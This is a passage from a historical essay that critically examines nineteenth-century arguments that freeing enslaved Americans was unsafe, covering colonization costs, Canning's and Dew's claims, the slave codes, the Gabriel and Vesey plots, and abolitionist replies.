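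Dew, who wanted to discourage colonization, calculated its cost for Virginia alone. To keep its Black population from growing, the state would have to remove about 6,000 people a year. Buying them at $200 each and transporting them at $30 each would cost $1.38 million a year, and he thought the costs of collecting, feeding and protecting them would raise the total above $2.4 million. Brodnax had reached a far lower figure by starting with free people, who did not have to be bought, and allowing $33.33 per person for passage and initial supplies.

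| Plan | People sent each year | Yearly cost | Yearly revenue for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson, buying and shipping everyone | 120,000 on average | $36 million | about $19 million (federal) |
| Dew, purchase and passage | 6,000 | $1.38 million | nearly $0.5 million (Virginia) |
| Dew, with settlement costs | 6,000 | over $2.4 million | nearly $0.5 million (Virginia) |
| Brodnax, free people first | 6,000 | $200,000 | nearly $0.5 million (Virginia) |

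Compensation for the owners made up most of the expense: two thirds of Jefferson's total and 87 percent of Dew's $1.38 million. These figures show that a government could not pay slaveholders full price and also ship the freed people abroad. Parliament compensated the West Indian owners a year after Dew wrote, but it had no plan to move anyone.

Dew's cleverer objection did not depend on the state's poverty. Traders already took more than 6,000 enslaved people a year out of Virginia for sale farther south. If the state entered the market, it would have to outbid those traders, and it would end up buying people they would have taken away anyway. Virginia's Black population would grow as before, and higher prices would encourage owners to raise more children for sale. This is a strong objection to Virginia paying for removal by itself. It is weaker against a national scheme, because each person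 Virginia bought and freed would mean one fewer person enslaved in Mississippi or Louisiana. It hardly applies to Brodnax's first stage, which involved no purchases.

But Brodnax's plan still needed somewhere to put people. He argued that there were enough ships, since 6,000 emigrants a year would occupy less than a hundred and seventieth of the American merchant fleet, and illegal slave traders were still carrying 100,000 people a year out of Africa. The main difficulty was settling so many people at once. A supporter of the Society told its annual meeting that a thousand arrivals in a single year might have destroyed the colony. Dew predicted that if Virginia sent 6,000 a year, a half or even three quarters would die in the first year or two. He was arguing for slavery and had good reason to exaggerate, but Shick's count shows terrible losses even when the Society was sending only about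 200 a year.

The Society never came near the required numbers. It had sent about 11,000 people to Liberia by 1860 and about 13,000 by 1867. By Jefferson's estimate of yearly increase, the enslaved population grew by 11,000 in a little over two months. Virginia's traders sold more people south every two years than the Society sent to Africa in four decades. In practice, slaveholders removed people by selling them, and according to a Virginia Quarterly Review article on a history of the state's slavery debate, defenders of slavery usually expected such sales to end slavery in Virginia.

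Dew then turned the failure of colonization into a defence of slavery. In *Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature* he argued that if removal was impracticable, and freedom without removal would bring worse horrors than slavery, the danger of insurrection was no reason to legislate. This argument holds only if freedom without removal would in fact have been worse, and calculations about ships and prices could not show that.

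### Garrison's attack

Garrison spoke for the Society as late as 1829, but in 1832 he published a long book against it, built largely from quotations from its own reports, speeches and magazine. He charged that its members had pledged not to oppose slavery, treated enslaved people as rightful property, and raised their price by removing competing free labour. He also accused them of slandering free Black people, and of telling the public that prejudice in America was unconquerable while doing a good deal to spread it. The second part of the book reprinted protests from Black meetings, beginning with Philadelphia's.

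Garrison judged a mixed organization by quoting its worst members, which gave too little credit to people like Finley. But his charge about prices was supported by Brodnax, who favored colonization. Brodnax assured slaveholders that removing free Black people could not lower the value of the people they held, and that if the state removed a quarter or half of the enslaved population, the rest would be worth more. The prospect of higher prices gave slaveholders a reason to join the scheme, but it was also a reason to expect that they would become less willing to free anyone as it went on.

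Garrison's best point was that the Society encouraged prejudice. It argued that Black people should be sent away because they could never rise in the United States, and its speakers toured the country describing them as degraded and dangerous. White listeners who believed these speakers had less reason to support schools or equal laws, the obvious ways to prove the Society wrong.

### Lincoln and Île-à-Vache

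Abraham Lincoln admired Clay and shared his interest in colonization, but he too saw that it was impractical. In 1854 he said his first impulse would be to free all enslaved people and send them to Liberia. He added that if they all landed there in a day, they would all perish within ten days, and that the world did not have enough ships or money to carry them.

As president, Lincoln nevertheless pursued smaller schemes. In 1862 Congress ended slavery in the District of Columbia and set aside $600,000 in all for voluntary colonization. That August Lincoln told a delegation of Black Washingtonians that without their race in the country there could be no war, and that it would be better for both races to separate. Frederick Douglass, the Black abolitionist who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, answered that Lincoln was reasoning like a thief who blames the horse for the theft. Lincoln hoped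 to start with a coal-mining settlement at Chiriquí, in what is now Panama, but the project collapsed after Central American governments objected and a scientific adviser reported that the coal was nearly worthless.

On 31 December 1862, the day before he signed the Emancipation Proclamation, Lincoln approved a contract with a promoter named Bernard Kock to settle 5,000 people on Île-à-Vache, an island off the south coast of Haiti, at $50 each. New York investors had taken over the contract by the time about 450 people, most of them recently out of slavery, sailed from Virginia in April 1863. Smallpox broke out on the voyage. The settlers found no proper houses on the island, and Kock ruled them so badly that they drove him off it. Dozens died. Lincoln sent a ship, which brought about 350 survivors back in March 1864. That July, Congress withdrew the colonization money, most of it unspent.

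Lincoln weakened the argument that safety required removal. In his annual message of December 1862 he still asked for money to colonize volunteers, but he told white readers who feared emancipation that freed people, if spread evenly over the country, would number one to every seven whites. He asked whether the one could greatly disturb the seven. Edwards had given the reverse ratio for most of the British islands. In Lincoln's view, colonization was a remedy for white hostility, and perhaps a way to make emancipation easier for Northern voters to accept. In 1865 about four million people became free without being sent abroad.

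### A safety plan or a postponement?

Some colonizationists clearly did want to free enslaved people. Of the roughly 11,000 people who went to Liberia before the Civil War, about 6,000 had been enslaved and were freed on condition that they leave, by owners who gave up valuable property to do so. The first party sent by Maryland's separate colonization society included people whose owners had freed them expressly for the voyage, according to the New York Review of Books. Legislators in Georgia and South Carolina believed the American Colonization Society was sincere, and denounced it as abolition in disguise.

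Others show no sign of wanting slavery to end. Bushrod Washington sold 54 people to buyers from Louisiana in 1821, while he was the Society's president. Anyone who believed that a growing enslaved population would one day destroy the country should have been alarmed by the arithmetic, which Jefferson had worked out in 1824 and which was in print by 1832. They could have pressed for a vastly larger programme or reconsidered whether freed people might live safely at home. Most of the Society's leaders instead kept raising money for a few hundred passages a year, far too few to make white Southerners safer by the leaders' own account of the danger.

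Most likely, colonization was a sincere plan for some members, but its general effect was to postpone emancipation. Politicians could say they would support emancipation once removal became practicable, which it never did. Clay was president of the Society when he told the Senate in 1839 that nobody had a practical scheme for separating the races. His 1851 will freed children born after the start of 1850 to the women he enslaved, but only when daughters turned 25 and sons 28, so the first would have sailed for Africa in 1875. Their wages from the last three years before freedom were to pay for the passage.

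## Canning and Dew on why freed people would be dangerous

If governments could not send freed people away, the argument from fear depended on what those people would do. Jefferson had expected them to remember their injuries and take revenge, but George Canning and Thomas Dew expected violence for other reasons. Canning, Britain's foreign secretary and leader of the House of Commons, told Parliament in 1824 that enslaved people did not yet know right from wrong. Dew argued in 1832 that they were affectionate and content, but that freedom would make them poor, idle and bitter. Both men thought enslaved people unfit for freedom, though Canning wanted slavery to end eventually and Dew wanted to keep it.

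### Canning's plan for Trinidad

In May 1823 the Commons resolved to improve the condition of enslaved people in the colonies and to prepare them for the civil rights of other British subjects. It wanted this done as soon as their well-being, the colonies' safety and the owners' property allowed. On 16 March 1824 Canning reported on the government's progress. It had issued an order for Trinidad, where it could experiment because the Crown governed without a local assembly.

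The order banned the whipping of women. Drivers could no longer carry whips into the field to make men work, though owners could still have men whipped as a punishment, after a delay, before witnesses and with a written record. The order also provided for religious teaching, encouraged marriage, forbade sales that split up families, protected enslaved people's property by law and set up a savings bank for them. Their religious teachers would certify those who understood an oath, so that courts could hear their evidence. Anyone who saved enough would have the right to buy his own freedom, or that of his wife or children.

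Canning opposed both permanent slavery and "sudden emancipation", and said that if he had to choose between them he might well leave things as they were. He called immediate freedom a "fatal gift" because he thought people could enjoy freedom safely only after earning it gradually. He also opposed a plan by Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the antislavery members in the Commons, to free the children of people then enslaved. Canning thought the plan would make the parents' own bondage intolerable and might lead them to envy their children. Pennsylvania had been freeing children on similar terms for more than forty years, but he did not consider whether parents there had reacted this way.

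Buxton welcomed the order but objected that it covered so few people. Trinidad had about 30,000 enslaved people, Jamaica 350,000 and Barbados 70,000. Canning meant to extend the order to St Lucia and Demerara, but in colonies with their own assemblies, including Jamaica and Barbados, he would rely on persuasion. Buxton also objected that, with no deadline, ten centuries might pass before slavery ended. That objection applies to any plan that delays freedom until people are ready for it. Canning set no standard of readiness that a whole population could meet, and he said improvement had to come through the masters, who stood to lose their labour force if it succeeded.

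### The creature in the "recent romance"

Canning told the Commons that an enslaved man had a man's strength but "the intellect only of a child". He said that freeing him suddenly would raise up a creature like the one in a "recent romance", whose hero builds a human form with a giant's muscles, fails to give it "a perception of right and wrong", and recoils too late from the monster he has made. Canning clearly meant *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. According to The Common Reader, a journal based at Washington University in St. Louis, he was most likely thinking of the stage version then popular in London, in which the creature cannot speak.

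The comparison depends on some large assumptions. Canning located the danger in the freed man's mind at the moment of release, which ruled out explaining any violence by what his owner had done to him or what white people did to him afterwards. He also cast Parliament as the scientist, as if it would be creating the people it freed, but they were adults, many with families, who had been making moral judgements all their lives. Finally, he assumed that these grown men would remain children until somebody in authority had improved them, although children grow up without anyone's permission.

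Canning's own proposals undercut the claim about right and wrong. He defended whipping men as a punishment by saying that they could "appreciate the justice" of it. He also thought that a father with enough money to free only one person would probably free his child before himself. Canning could have replied that such a father would have had years of religious teaching by then, but that reply would not cover whipping, because the rule on whipping was to apply at once.

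Shelley's creature is also very different from the one Canning described. Victor Frankenstein flees from it in horror on the night it comes to life. It learns to speak and read by watching a poor family, and secretly gathers firewood for them. They drive it away when it shows itself, and a man shoots it after it has saved a girl from drowning. It begins to kill only after this. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it tells its maker, and it promises to live far from people if he will make it a companion. Percy Shelley, the novelist's husband, praised the grandeur and intellectual power of its last speech in his review *On "Frankenstein"*.

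The creature in the book knows right from wrong, which is why its treatment makes it so angry. The novel partly supports Canning, because the creature is too strong for anyone to control once it turns hostile, and its first victim is a child who has done it little harm. But if the story held a lesson for Parliament, it was that people who free others should not then abandon or reject them.

### Dew on contentment and murder

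Jefferson had described enslaved people as enemies of those who held them. Dew answered that the enslaved person "generally loves the master and his family" and no merrier being existed on earth. He thought a general rising was "morally impossible" among people as civilized as enslaved Americans, because their whole education and way of life were against it. He dismissed Nat Turner as "a demented fanatic" and pointed out that many owners had armed the people they held to help put down Turner's rising.

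Dew thought white Southerners were safer than Londoners, who by his account suffered a murder or a burglary every night. Outside the towns, he wrote, Virginians hardly ever locked their houses. He estimated that two centuries of Southern insurrections had killed fewer than a hundred people. He must have left out the Black dead, because Mark, in *T. R. Dew's A Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature*, says at least 55 white and 120 Black people died in Turner's rising alone. Dew relied on force as well as affection, boasting that with one man in every hundred serving as police, white people could keep down insurrection in any large country.

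Yet Dew predicted that emancipation, "whether gradual or rapid", would bring plots, murders and insurrections. He thought that if Virginia freed people gradually, those still in slavery would kill to get their freedom. If it freed everyone quickly, poverty and unequal treatment would drive the freed people to revenge. He imagined insurrections every year and perhaps a murder every day, with white people taking vengeance in turn. As a warning he cited Guatemala City, where a traveller had reported nearly 1,500 stabbings in 1827, three or four hundred of them fatal. But Central America had few enslaved people when it abolished slavery in 1824, and it was in a civil war in 1827.

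| | Canning, 1824 | Dew, 1832 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of slavery | End it by stages, with no date | Keep it, perhaps for ever |
| Enslaved people's character | Adult strength, a child's understanding | Affectionate, content, fairly civilized |
| Effect of sudden emancipation | Violence by people with no moral sense | Want and resentment, then murder |
| Effect of gradual emancipation | Safe if individuals earn it; promising it to the next generation would unsettle the present one | People still enslaved would kill to be free |
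| What to do | Religious teaching, family life, property, self-purchase | Police, and economic growth that would attract white labour |

### Harmless in slavery, murderous in freedom

The same people can be peaceful in slavery and violent in freedom, since behaviour depends on circumstances as well as character. In Dew's best explanation, enslaved people had little reason to rob or kill for gain because their owners fed and housed them. He thought that once free they would work as little as possible, and that the resulting poverty would lead them into crime. He also expected them to be bitterly disappointed, because white people would go on treating them as inferiors despite their equality in law. Dew compared free Black Northerners to Tantalus, the figure in Greek myth who could never reach the water in front of him.

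The point about disappointment is plausible, because people often resent a broken promise more than a hardship they never expected to escape. But by this reasoning, as in Jefferson's point about white prejudice, the danger comes from white conduct, and the natural remedy is to keep the promise. Dew avoided this conclusion by assuming that laws could not change prejudice.

Want also has obvious remedies, such as land and wages, but Dew insisted that freed people would not work even then. One of his examples was the estate of Steele, a Barbados planter who divided land among the people there and paid them for their labour. Dew quoted two hostile witnesses, who said that the estate had failed and that its people were glad to return to the old system. The experiment lasted thirty years, yet neither witness mentioned a plot or a murder in the passages Dew quoted. The case is a limited test because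 Steele's workers were not fully free. But Dew treated it as a test of freedom and used it to argue that freed people would soon long for a master again, which is hard to reconcile with the fear of a murder every day.

Dew's explanation does not work for gradual emancipation. People waiting for their freedom would still have food, housing and the masters they supposedly loved, so poverty after slavery could not explain why they would kill. Dew thought that the sight of other people's freedom would destroy their contentment, and that a philanthropist's whisper could do the same. A worker who is happy with his wages may become unhappy when he learns that a colleague earns more, but such workers rarely commit murder, and Dew had said that the moral education of enslaved people made murder almost unthinkable to them. If they would kill for freedom as soon as it seemed possible, they had probably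 wanted it all along and seen no way to get it.

His evidence of contentment came from slaveholders, who could punish enslaved people for showing grief. Enslaved people therefore had good reason to look happy in front of their owners, and the owners were poorly placed to judge whether they were. On the night of Canning's speech, Buxton described a case from 1817 in which a West Indian planter named Huggins had two men flogged and then called for "the ladies that are crying". The men's sister, Thisbe, received more than twenty lashes. When Huggins told her to cry now, she answered that she had not cried. Huggins had ordered the father of all three to do the whipping, and the father begged him to stop.

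Dew claimed that hundreds of enslaved people would desert a husband, wife or parent to follow a kind master. Mark contrasts Dew's claims with the memoirs of people who escaped from slavery. Frederick Douglass wrote that his mother walked to see him at night after a day's work in the fields, although she faced a whipping if she was not back by sunrise. One family's story can't show how two million people felt, but Dew quoted no enslaved person to support his account.

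### The convict figures

Dew also used statistics to argue that freedom made Black people criminal. By his figures, Virginia convicted about 71 people a year, or one in every 16,000 white people, one in 22,000 enslaved people and one in 5,000 free Black people. In Massachusetts, free Black people were one in 75 of the population but one in six of the imprisoned convicts. He inferred that free Black people were more degraded in Massachusetts than in a slave state.

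These figures measure punishment by the state, which is a poor guide to how enslaved and free people behaved. Owners punished most offences by enslaved people themselves, without going to court. Dew wrote that an enslaved man would rob a hen-roost and that free Black people bought goods stolen from masters, but his figures can have included little of this theft. He also described how Northern police watched free Black people more closely than anyone else and hunted them from place to place, which would have raised arrests whatever their conduct. Free Black people were also poorer than white people, and in Virginia they could not testify against white people. The Massachusetts figure counts people in prison, whereas Virginia's rates count new convictions, so longer sentences could make Massachusetts look worse.

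The Virginia numbers are also small. By Dew's account, free Black people made up less than an eighth of the convicts, or fewer than nine a year. His reasoning would also imply that slavery could have improved white Virginians, since enslaved people had a lower conviction rate than white people.

Even taken at face value, the figures contradict his forecast. Virginia had about 470,000 enslaved people in 1830. If courts had convicted them at the free Black rate, there would have been about 94 convictions a year, for crimes of every kind, instead of about 21. Many crimes never lead to a conviction, but Dew was predicting something like 365 murders. He also cited no insurrections by free Black Virginians.

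### How Dew quoted Canning

Dew ended his case against emancipation by quoting Canning's comparison with the monster almost word for word. He left out the lines in which Canning explained that he was describing a sudden emancipation of unprepared people, and that he himself "would proceed gradually". Dew's extract closes with words from much later in the speech, to the effect that Parliament could not do good "by sudden and violent measures", but omits the rest of the sentence, in which Canning recommended slow and steady ones. Dew may have copied an extract that somebody else had already cut, but either way it made Canning, who supported gradual emancipation, appear to oppose emancipation altogether. According to a biographical note on House Divided, a Dickinson College history site, Dew's essay circulated even more widely after 1852, when a collection of Southern proslavery writings reprinted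 it.

The quotation also conflicts with Dew's own description of enslaved people. When he argued against freeing them, he compared them to Canning's creature, which has no perception of right and wrong. A few pages later, he argued that it was safe to keep them enslaved because Black Americans had absorbed "the principles, the sentiments, and feelings" of white people and so would never rise together.

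## Slave codes, patrols and bans on reading

Dew's confidence that white Southerners could police slavery indefinitely rested on more than a century of legislation. Southern legislators assumed that enslaved people would revolt if they could arm themselves, meet and make plans, and that strict enough laws could prevent it, so they tended to pass stricter laws after a revolt scare.

### South Carolina after Stono

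On 9 September 1739 about twenty enslaved men broke into a store near the Stono River, outside Charleston, killed the storekeepers and took guns. They marched towards Spanish Florida, where the Spanish offered freedom to people who escaped from the British colonies. They beat drums to attract recruits and killed white people as they went, until the militia caught up with them that afternoon. *The South Carolina Slave Code, 1740* puts the dead at about 20 white people and at least 100 enslaved people, in a colony where enslaved people outnumbered whites two to one.

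According to EBSCO, legislators had already spent months debating a new slave code when the uprising made them hurry. In May 1740 they passed *An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves*. The South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Codes* notes that the act remained the basis of slavery in the state until 1865 and influenced codes across the South.

Under the act, enslaved people who left their plantation or town needed a signed ticket or a white companion. Any white person could stop and question someone who had neither, and could lawfully kill an enslaved person who struck back. No more than seven enslaved men could travel together on a main road without a white person. The legislators fined owners who allowed drums or horns. They also barred enslaved people from keeping boats, raising livestock or trading for themselves, because they thought these activities gave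 enslaved people chances to plot. Anyone who taught an enslaved person to write was fined £100, but teaching reading remained legal. One reason for the difference was that a person who could write could forge a ticket.

Two justices of the peace and three to five local landowners tried capital cases, usually within three days of the arrest. They chose the method of execution they thought would best deter others. If they convicted several people of rebellion, they could show mercy to some but had to execute at least one as an example. The treasury paid owners for most of the people executed, so that owners would have less reason to hide crimes. The legislators also declared that every killing during the suppression of the Stono rising had been lawful, even without a trial.

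The act also put some limits on owners. It capped the working day at fifteen hours in summer and fourteen in winter, and set a fine of £700 for murdering an enslaved person. An enslaved person who killed a white person faced death, unless the killing was accidental or in defence of the master.

### Patrols

Patrols enforced these rules, mostly at night. South Carolina drew its patrols from the militia, and a separate act of 1740 also required plantation owners to serve, including women, who could send substitutes. A patrol was usually a captain and a few men who covered a district on horseback. They could search enslaved people's houses for weapons and stolen goods, break up gatherings, and give up to twenty lashes to anyone they caught without a ticket. In Virginia, militia officers sent similar parties to inspect enslaved people's quarters.

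Many white men disliked patrol duty and paid a fine or hired a substitute, as Jamaican planters had done under their own security law. Patrols therefore tended to be diligent after an alarm and slack a year or two later. Enslaved people learned the patrols' habits. Some, interviewed in old age in the 1930s, remembered stretching vines across a road to knock the riders off their horses.

### Gabriel's plot and the reward for informers

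Patrols did not uncover the best-known plot in Virginia. Gabriel, an enslaved blacksmith, planned to enter Richmond by force on 30 August 1800, seize the state armory and hold Governor James Monroe hostage to bargain for freedom, according to the Library of Virginia's *Gabriel's Conspiracy*. A severe storm kept his men from gathering, and two enslaved men, Pharoah and Tom, told their owners' family about the plan. Virginia hanged more than two dozen people, although the conspirators had killed nobody.

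In January 1801 the legislature authorized the governor to buy Pharoah and Tom and free them. *An ACT to purchase Pharoah and Tom* gives the reason: "sound policy dictates, that rewards should be held out" to people who had done the state essential service. South Carolina later freed two informers and gave them pensions. Such rewards meant that any recruit might betray a plot, and they were valuable partly because freedom was so hard to get otherwise. They also suggest that legislators did not share Dew's belief that enslaved people were content, since freedom would not reward people who did not want it.

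Virginian legislators had long treated manumission as a matter of security. Enduring Connections' *Record #118 from Laws and Legislation Related to Slavery and Free Blacks* summarizes a 1723 law that set the death penalty for conspiring to rebel and restricted the freeing of enslaved people. The legislature relaxed the restriction in 1782 but became stricter again after Gabriel's plot. In 1804 it acted against enslaved people's night meetings, including those at places of worship. In 1806 it passed the law that Coles later had to plan around.

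Under *An ACT to amend the several laws concerning slaves*, newly freed people who stayed in Virginia for more than twelve months lost their freedom, and the overseers of the poor could sell them and spend the proceeds on poor relief. Courts could later permit individuals to stay, but an 1816 act shows that they could also withdraw that permission. Monticello's *Living Free in Virginia* describes dozens of free Black people, including members of the Hemings family, who were charged with "remaining in the Commonwealth without leave". Gabriel and nearly all the men hanged with him had been enslaved, so the law penalized people who had played little part in his plot.

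### The Charleston trials of 1822

Denmark Vesey was a carpenter in Charleston who had bought his freedom with lottery winnings. *Power and Confession* (Spady, 2011) summarizes the traditional account of his plot, in which Vesey and his allies recruited people in the city and the countryside to seize Charleston's weapons, burn the town and sail to Haiti, until informers reported them. The authorities hanged 35 men, including Vesey, and transported 38 more. The city's African Methodist Episcopal church, to which many of the accused belonged, was destroyed.

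In December 1822 South Carolina passed the first Negro Seamen Act, which required sheriffs to jail free Black sailors while their ships were in port. The state could sell a sailor into slavery if his captain did not pay for his keep. William Johnson, a Supreme Court justice from Charleston, found the act unconstitutional in 1823, but local officials kept enforcing it. The state senate resolved that the duty to guard against insurrection was "paramount to all laws, all treaties, all constitutions". The senators shared Clay's premise that self-preservation outweighs justice, but they applied it to free men from other states and countries and used it to override the federal courts.

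Historians still dispute whether the plot existed as the court described it. In 2001 the historian Michael Johnson compared the manuscript trial record with the report the court published that autumn, and concluded that the judges had created the conspiracy. The first man they questioned denied everything until he had spent a week in solitary confinement. In the June sessions, witnesses testified without the accused present. Three prisoners, two of them already sentenced to death, gave about three quarters of the testimony in July, and none of the three was hanged. The court convicted 92 percent of the men whom at least two of them testified against. Of the 35 men who were hanged, 24 have no recorded testimony.

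The evidence was sometimes very thin. The court sentenced Dublin Morris to death after one witness said Morris had admitted joining and another said Morris had once mentioned hearing of the plan. Searchers found no stockpile of weapons, but the court's report argued that this did not mean there were none. As a warning about confessions, Michael Johnson cited two white brothers in Vermont who confessed in 1819, in convincing detail, to murdering a man who then turned up alive in New Jersey.

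Michael Johnson's critics answered with evidence from outside the courtroom. In *Jacobins of the Lowcountry*, Paquette (2002) cited confessions that condemned men made to ministers, and the recollections of a free man from Vesey's workshop, which generally agreed with the official story. He also noted that the two most prominent critics of the trials, Justice Johnson and Governor Thomas Bennett, believed there had been some kind of plot. Spady relied on two early informers, George Wilson and Joe LaRoche. Nobody had arrested Wilson or forced him to speak, and LaRoche incriminated himself by telling the court when he would have joined. In 2011 Spady saw no consensus among historians, and *Fugitive Movements*, a later essay collection he edited, again challenges Michael Johnson's view.

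Wilson's and LaRoche's statements are good evidence that some men were seriously discussing an uprising. They are weaker evidence that there were thousands of recruits and a detailed plan of attack, because much of that story comes from prisoners who were bargaining for their lives. The confessions to ministers help, but condemned men could still hope to save themselves by what they said.

The trials also show how a frightened court can produce the evidence it expects to find. The judges spared men who confirmed the plot, hanged men who denied it or said nothing, and explained away the missing weapons. Judging this way, they would have found a large conspiracy whether or not one existed, so the number of convictions can't show how dangerous Charleston was. Yet white South Carolinians cited the trials as proof that they needed stricter laws. Justice Johnson wrote to Jefferson that if people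 came to believe they were in "a struggle for Life or Death", they might commit any excess.

### Walker's *Appeal* and the bans on reading

In 1829 David Walker, the Bostonian who claimed America for Black people, published his *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World*. He urged enslaved people to throw off slavery, by force if necessary, and tried to frighten white readers with the prospect. *Imagining a Future South* (Leavell, 2011) reports that the pamphlet went through three editions by 1830. Walker sent copies south by post and with sailors who visited his used-clothing shop. The pamphlet reached Charleston despite the Seamen Act, and in 1830 officials there caught a white steward from a ship handing out copies.

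Legislators responded by trying to control which publications came into their states and who could read them. The Equal Justice Initiative describes a North Carolina law under which anyone who brought in a publication likely to inspire resistance faced whipping and a year in prison for a first offence, and death for a second. The table lists the main bans on teaching from these years.

| State | Date | What the law banned | Penalty for white teachers |
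|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | December 1829 | Teaching any Black person, enslaved or free, to read or write | Up to $500 and jail |
| North Carolina | Winter of 1830–31 | Teaching enslaved people to read or write | $100 to $200, or prison |
| Virginia | April 1831 | Meetings to teach free Black people; teaching groups of enslaved people for pay | Up to $50 and two months in jail for teaching free people; $10 to $100 for teaching enslaved people |
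| South Carolina | 1834 | Teaching enslaved people to read or write | Up to $100 and six months in prison |

The first three of these bans passed before Nat Turner's revolt began in August 1831, although people often describe the bans as a reaction to it. The Tarborough Southerner listed North Carolina's ban among the state's new laws on 18 January 1831, and the Zinn Education Project's *April 7, 1831* links Virginia's ban to Walker's pamphlet and earlier uprisings. North Carolina had first banned such teaching in 1818, according to ANCHOR, an online history of the state.

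North Carolina's legislators declared in the first lines of the act that literacy lessons tended to make enslaved people dissatisfied and to lead to "insurrection and rebellion". If reading made enslaved people dissatisfied, their supposed contentment depended on keeping them ignorant. The act still allowed people to teach them arithmetic, which was useful to owners. A free Black person who taught them to read faced 20 to 39 lashes, and an enslaved person who did so faced 39.

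Frederick Douglass described in his 1845 autobiography how reading had this effect on him. As a boy in Baltimore, he was learning his letters from Sophia Auld, the mistress of the house, when her husband Hugh stopped the lessons. Hugh Auld said reading would "forever unfit him to be a slave" and make him unhappy. Douglass decided that anything Auld feared so much must be worth having, and he traded bread to poor white boys for lessons. He then bought a schoolbook, *The Columbian Orator*, which included a dialogue in which an enslaved man argues so well that his master frees him.

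Auld was right that reading would make Douglass miserable, because it showed him the injustice of his position but no way out. But Douglass used his education to escape. In 1836 he forged passes for himself and several friends who planned to flee by water to the North, but someone betrayed them. He escaped alone two years later. Maryland had no law against teaching him, but Auld's warning shows that owners could enforce the same policy at home.

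The fear that reading would lead to revolt had some basis, since both Vesey and Turner could read. But the historian W. E. B. Du Bois estimated that about 5 percent of enslaved people, nearly 200,000, could read by 1860, and very few of them joined an insurrection. Some officials distinguished between safe and unsafe teachers. Paquette reports that when Governor Robert Hayne of South Carolina tried to enforce his state's ban, a Charleston minister defied him. Hayne gave way and told the minister, "Do as you please, only keep it to yourself."

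### Did the system prevent revolts?

Large revolts were rare in the United States. Between Stono and the Civil War there were only two, one in Louisiana in 1811 and Turner's, and white forces crushed both within days. The codes probably helped keep revolts rare. People who could not travel, meet or write freely struggled to organize over any distance, and the reward for informing made it dangerous to recruit strangers.

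The Caribbean colonies had slave codes similar to those on the mainland but many more revolts. South Carolina's early codes borrowed heavily from those of Barbados, a small, mostly flat island with a relatively large white population. Barbados had no major rising until 1816. Jamaica also had harsh laws, but it was mountainous and had a very small white minority, and enslaved people there rebelled repeatedly. This comparison suggests that geography and the size of the white population mattered at least as much as the codes.

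*Black Rebellion*, a nineteenth-century history by the white abolitionist Higginson, describes how terrain helped Jamaica's Maroons, communities of people who had escaped slavery. They fought from ravines whose entrances admitted one man at a time, and the assembly passed forty-four acts and spent at least £250,000 over forty years without defeating them. In the late 1730s the colony signed treaties that recognized their freedom. One large group also received 1,500 acres and promised in return to keep the peace and not to shelter runaways. The peace lasted more than fifty years, until officials publicly whipped two young Maroons and a new dispute began. It shows that white colonists could live beside armed Black people who had fought them, although the bargain helped to protect slavery and so is no model for emancipation.

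American rebels had few such refuges. White people outnumbered enslaved people by about two to one across the slave states, and they had guns, militias and the federal army. By the nineteenth century, most enslaved Americans had been born in the country and had families whom their owners could punish or sell. Someone who hated slavery but judged the chances of success realistically might never rebel, even without night patrols.

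### Laws that blocked safer ways out

The codes also prevented the preparation for freedom that gradualists such as Canning recommended. South Carolina's 1740 code barred enslaved people from trading for themselves and from owning the animals and boats they might have used to earn money. Later laws also denied them schooling.

Slave states also made manumission harder. From 1820 an owner in South Carolina needed an act of the legislature to free anyone. Virginia's 1806 law still let owners free people, but those freed often had to choose between their freedom and relatives who were still enslaved. Such laws reduced the number of free Black people who could have shown their white neighbours that freedom was safe. This helped make the fifth premise, that there was no safe way to free people, look true.

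A defender could answer that legislators closed these routes because they thought the routes were dangerous, and could cite Walker, a free man who could write, and Vesey, who was also free. That position is consistent, but people who held it could not also say they were waiting for enslaved people to become ready for freedom.

Some slaveholders opposed the bans on reading. John Belton O'Neall, a South Carolina judge, wrote in *The Negro Law of South Carolina* (1848) that the state's 1834 ban had come from "a feverish state of excitement" over outside interference. He thought the excitement had passed and hoped that "wise, humane and fearless masters" would repeal the ban and others like it. The legislature kept it until slavery ended.

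## The reply that slavery itself causes rebellion

The legislators who wrote the slave codes treated revolt as a danger that strict control could contain. Many abolitionists answered that slavery created the danger. They argued that enslaved people rebelled because owners whipped them, sold their relatives and took their labour, so harsher control would give them more reason to rebel.

### Seneca and Heyrick

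The Roman philosopher Seneca, a rich man who held many people in slavery, made a version of this argument around AD 64 in his forty-seventh letter to his friend Lucilius. According to a Roman proverb, a man had as many enemies as he had slaves. Seneca answered, "They are not enemies when we acquire them; we make them enemies." He described masters who had enslaved people beaten for coughing while serving dinner. He wrote that in earlier times, masters had let enslaved people talk at dinner, and those people had kept silent under torture to protect their masters.

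Seneca wanted masters to be kinder but denied that he was urging them to free the people they enslaved, so a planter who thought himself humane could have agreed with him. Jefferson went further in Query XVIII, where he blamed slavery itself for turning enslaved people into enemies, but he still wanted emancipation to wait for the masters' consent.

Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester who urged British families to stop buying West Indian sugar, argued against delaying emancipation in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824). She finished the pamphlet after learning how courts had punished people who joined a large revolt in Demerara in August 1823. The courts had hanged some and sentenced others to a thousand lashes and a lifetime of labour in chains. She wrote that an owner had sold one of the hanged men away from his wife of eighteen years and their ten children. An overseer had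 taken another rebel's wife as his mistress.

Heyrick asked whether the men sentenced in Demerara had not acted in "self-defence from the most degrading, intolerable oppression". She said only that no cause could better excuse a revolt, "if it cannot justify" one. But she pointed out that Britons were then sending arms to Greeks who had rebelled against Ottoman rule, and she suspected that some of those Britons approved of the Demerara sentences.

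Her appeal to self-defence is a serious problem for the premise that self-preservation outweighs justice. If people may use force to preserve themselves, enslaved people had the better claim to do so, because their owners were already harming them, while the owners were mostly guarding against an attack they predicted.

Heyrick also argued that emancipation would be safe. Freed people would still be subject to the criminal law, and white colonists would still have most of the wealth and weapons. She admitted that people who broke their own chains might take "terrible vengeance", but thought that people freed by others would lose the motive for it. Jefferson would have replied that freed people would still remember their injuries. Heyrick relied on the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson, who had studied more than 500,000 freed people, most of them in Saint-Domingue, and reported no acts of revenge.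 Free people with families, homes and wages also have more to lose by fighting, though Heyrick did not spell out this reason.

### Buxton's list of failed forecasts

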